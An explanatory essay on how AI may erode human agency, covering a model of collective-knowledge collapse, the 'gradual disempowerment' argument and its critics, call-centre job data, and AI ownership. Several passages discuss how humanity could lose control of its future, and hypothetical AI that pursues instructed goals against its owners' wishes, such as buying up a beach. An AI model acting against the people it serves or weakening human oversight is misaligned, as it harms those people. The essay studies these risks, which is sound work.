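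Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. In the model, effort is proportional to the reward raised to a power, ε. When the stock, X, is very small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. If ε is more than 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than the necessary effort, so a stock that drops below a critical level falls to zero. If the AI is accurate enough, this happens from any starting level. If ε is less than 4, more accurate AI still lowers the stock, but the stock settles above zero.

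A value of 4 is drastic, because halving the reward for learning would cut effort to a sixteenth. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this quantity. Compulsory training, such as doctors receive, would make effort respond less to the reward.

People can end up worse off even without a collapse. Each improvement in already accurate advice helps them less, while each further loss of shared knowledge harms them more, so in the model their welfare is highest when the AI is only moderately accurate. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the policy that would follow as a temporary moratorium on AI agents and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. The critique calls this politically infeasible. The policy would also require a government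 to withhold advice that helps the recipient.

In the model, sharing what people learn more widely always helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. In very large communities, the highest AI accuracy at which shared knowledge can survive grows only with the logarithm of the number of people sharing it. Growing from one million to ten million people therefore adds about as much protection as growing from ten million to a hundred million.

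The bleakest results also depend on assuming that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge and that AI contributes no general knowledge itself. The second assumption is hard to defend now. Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, and Paliskara and colleagues mention that many AI agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version of their model in which AI generates knowledge. In that version, some knowledge survives even in the worst outcome, but AI still discourages people from learning.

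The model also treats each generation as a set of identical people who are replaced all at once. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that including overlapping generations would change the results about collapse. Older people can pass on what they know even when the young have little reason to work it out for themselves.

The critique cites a 25% fall in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. This fits the model's first step, in which people who get help from AI contribute less in public. The decline doesn't establish that programmers know less, since some of the missing questions may already have been answered on the site.

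### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear a much larger loss. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
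2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system cause losses in the others.
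6. People eventually become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. If AI did the work instead, companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Even reluctant managers would feel pressure to delegate to AI, because a company that insisted on close human oversight might lose business to one that didn't.

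Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that AI systems could spread by themselves would not face this limit. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence over the modern states around them.

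Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives even a dictator some reason for restraint. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines might need its citizens even less.

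Replacing lost wages can turn an economic problem into a political one. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, AI could give almost everybody more options in private life, including better medicine, more free time and a tireless assistant. People would gain agency in the areas they control individually but collectively lose the ability to change the laws and economy they live under.

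### Votes, shares and laws

Some critics doubt that humanity could gradually lose power if AI systems did what people wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people could lose power without any AI seeking it, but argues that these scenarios still rely on AI being misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of the people it should serve. It also considers them much less worrying than scenarios in which AI does seek power. If obedient AI made a few owners rich and everyone else powerless, those few humans would still be in control.

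Kulveit and colleagues argue that each AI might follow its instructions while the whole system drifts away from what people want. A company's AI could maximise profits and a ministry's could cut costs, both as instructed, and together produce a result that nobody chose. Company owners might dislike that result but fear losing to competitors if they changed course alone.

People can also have influence without working. A retired teacher receives a share of companies' profits through a pension fund, and if ordinary people owned enough shares in AI companies, they could live on the returns when their wages disappeared. This would protect their incomes better than their influence, because small shareholders rarely decide what a company does. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power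 to entrepreneurs. Ownership would also have to become widespread before most people lost the income they need to buy shares.

The retired teacher's vote also counts as much as a worker's. Norway has received large oil revenues for decades and has remained a democracy, so a state with another source of money can still be responsive to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still work, pay taxes and serve as police officers. Its example shows that established institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens, but no country has yet tested whether they survive when it hardly depends on them at all.

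Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws. But voters could use AI to understand bills they would never have read, and courts could require officials to give reasons that people can follow. Governments could also tax AI revenue, restrict what AI systems may own or reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignore them may gain an advantage.

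*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios in general for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. People who were losing their jobs and influence might instead strike, riot or elect governments that halted the process. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario therefore requires that people notice too late or fail to act together.

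The argument depends mostly on two premises. The first is that AI will replace human work almost completely. If people were still needed for even a few essential jobs, those workers could bargain or refuse to work, although everyone else would depend on their goodwill. The second is that institutions serve people mainly because they need people. If votes, rights and habits of public service influence institutions regardless of that need, people could keep their influence after their labour lost its value. Oil states give some support to the second premise, but Norway is evidence against its strongest form.

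### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres are an early test of whether employers need fewer people when they use AI, because chatbots can already do part of the work. The customer-support agents who solved more problems per hour with an AI assistant benefited as individuals, but a company may hire fewer agents if each one solves more problems.

In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reported that employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly figures since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other white-collar work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing.

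This comparison makes a general economic slump an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centres, such as customers switching to ordinary apps and websites for things they used to phone about.

In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures are evidence against the hope that automation mostly frees people for better work. But people also left call centres for worse jobs before chatbots, so we would need to compare these figures with an earlier period to see what AI changed.

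The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, appears to contradict the global trend. Its contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to industry figures in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. That total includes work other than answering calls. Both trends can be real, since companies may cut jobs in rich countries and move some of the remaining work to Manila. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier, and AI translation could lower that barrier.

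As Punongbayan points out, growth doesn't rule out displacement by AI. Companies may have cut some jobs while adding others, and they might have hired even more people without AI. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that the industry's revenue kept rising while its job growth slowed. In the United States, too, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Counts of dismissed workers miss slower hiring because they leave out young people who were never hired.

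Even perfect employment figures would measure agency only indirectly. A woman who leaves a night shift for a lower-paid job near her children may gain control over her life, while a man who keeps his job may lose control over his work if he now reads from a script that an AI writes. We also can't infer much from a 5.3% fall in one occupation about a future in which AI does nearly all work. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking more direct signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

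### Who owns the AI and who sets its aims

Suppose an AI system becomes able to run an entire fish cannery that employs 300 people in a small town. If a distant company owns the cannery, the workers lose their wages and can no longer win concessions by striking. If the townspeople own it, they receive the profits and can vote on how to use them.

In both cases, the workers lose their bargaining power because the AI can run the plant without them. Ownership determines whether they get another source of income and influence. Researchers who studied only the first town before and after automation would attribute to AI an effect that depended partly on who owned it.

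Owning a system is also different from setting its aims. The townspeople might hold their shares through a fund whose manager tells the AI to maximise profit, and the AI could then buy up the beach for storage against the wishes of most of the owners. A town council could forbid this without owning any shares. Someone who rents an AI agent gives it daily instructions, but the company that provides it can change what it will do. People who see dependence on a provider as a loss of freedom worry about this power.

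The way a society organises AI can matter even if ownership and capability stay the same. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that collect what people believe and feed a summary back to them. In the model, replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject, and this harm comes from centralisation rather than from more capable AI.

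Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to represent their interests and help them keep up with a faster economy. The simulations with separate agents suggest that such delegates would need shared rules. As one remedy, Paliskara and colleagues added an agent to direct the others. When they told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users got more valuable work done than with a single agent serving everyone. The researchers had decided in advance what each job was worth. In a real laboratory, whoever made that decision would largely determine whose research got done, even if every scientist had her own agent.
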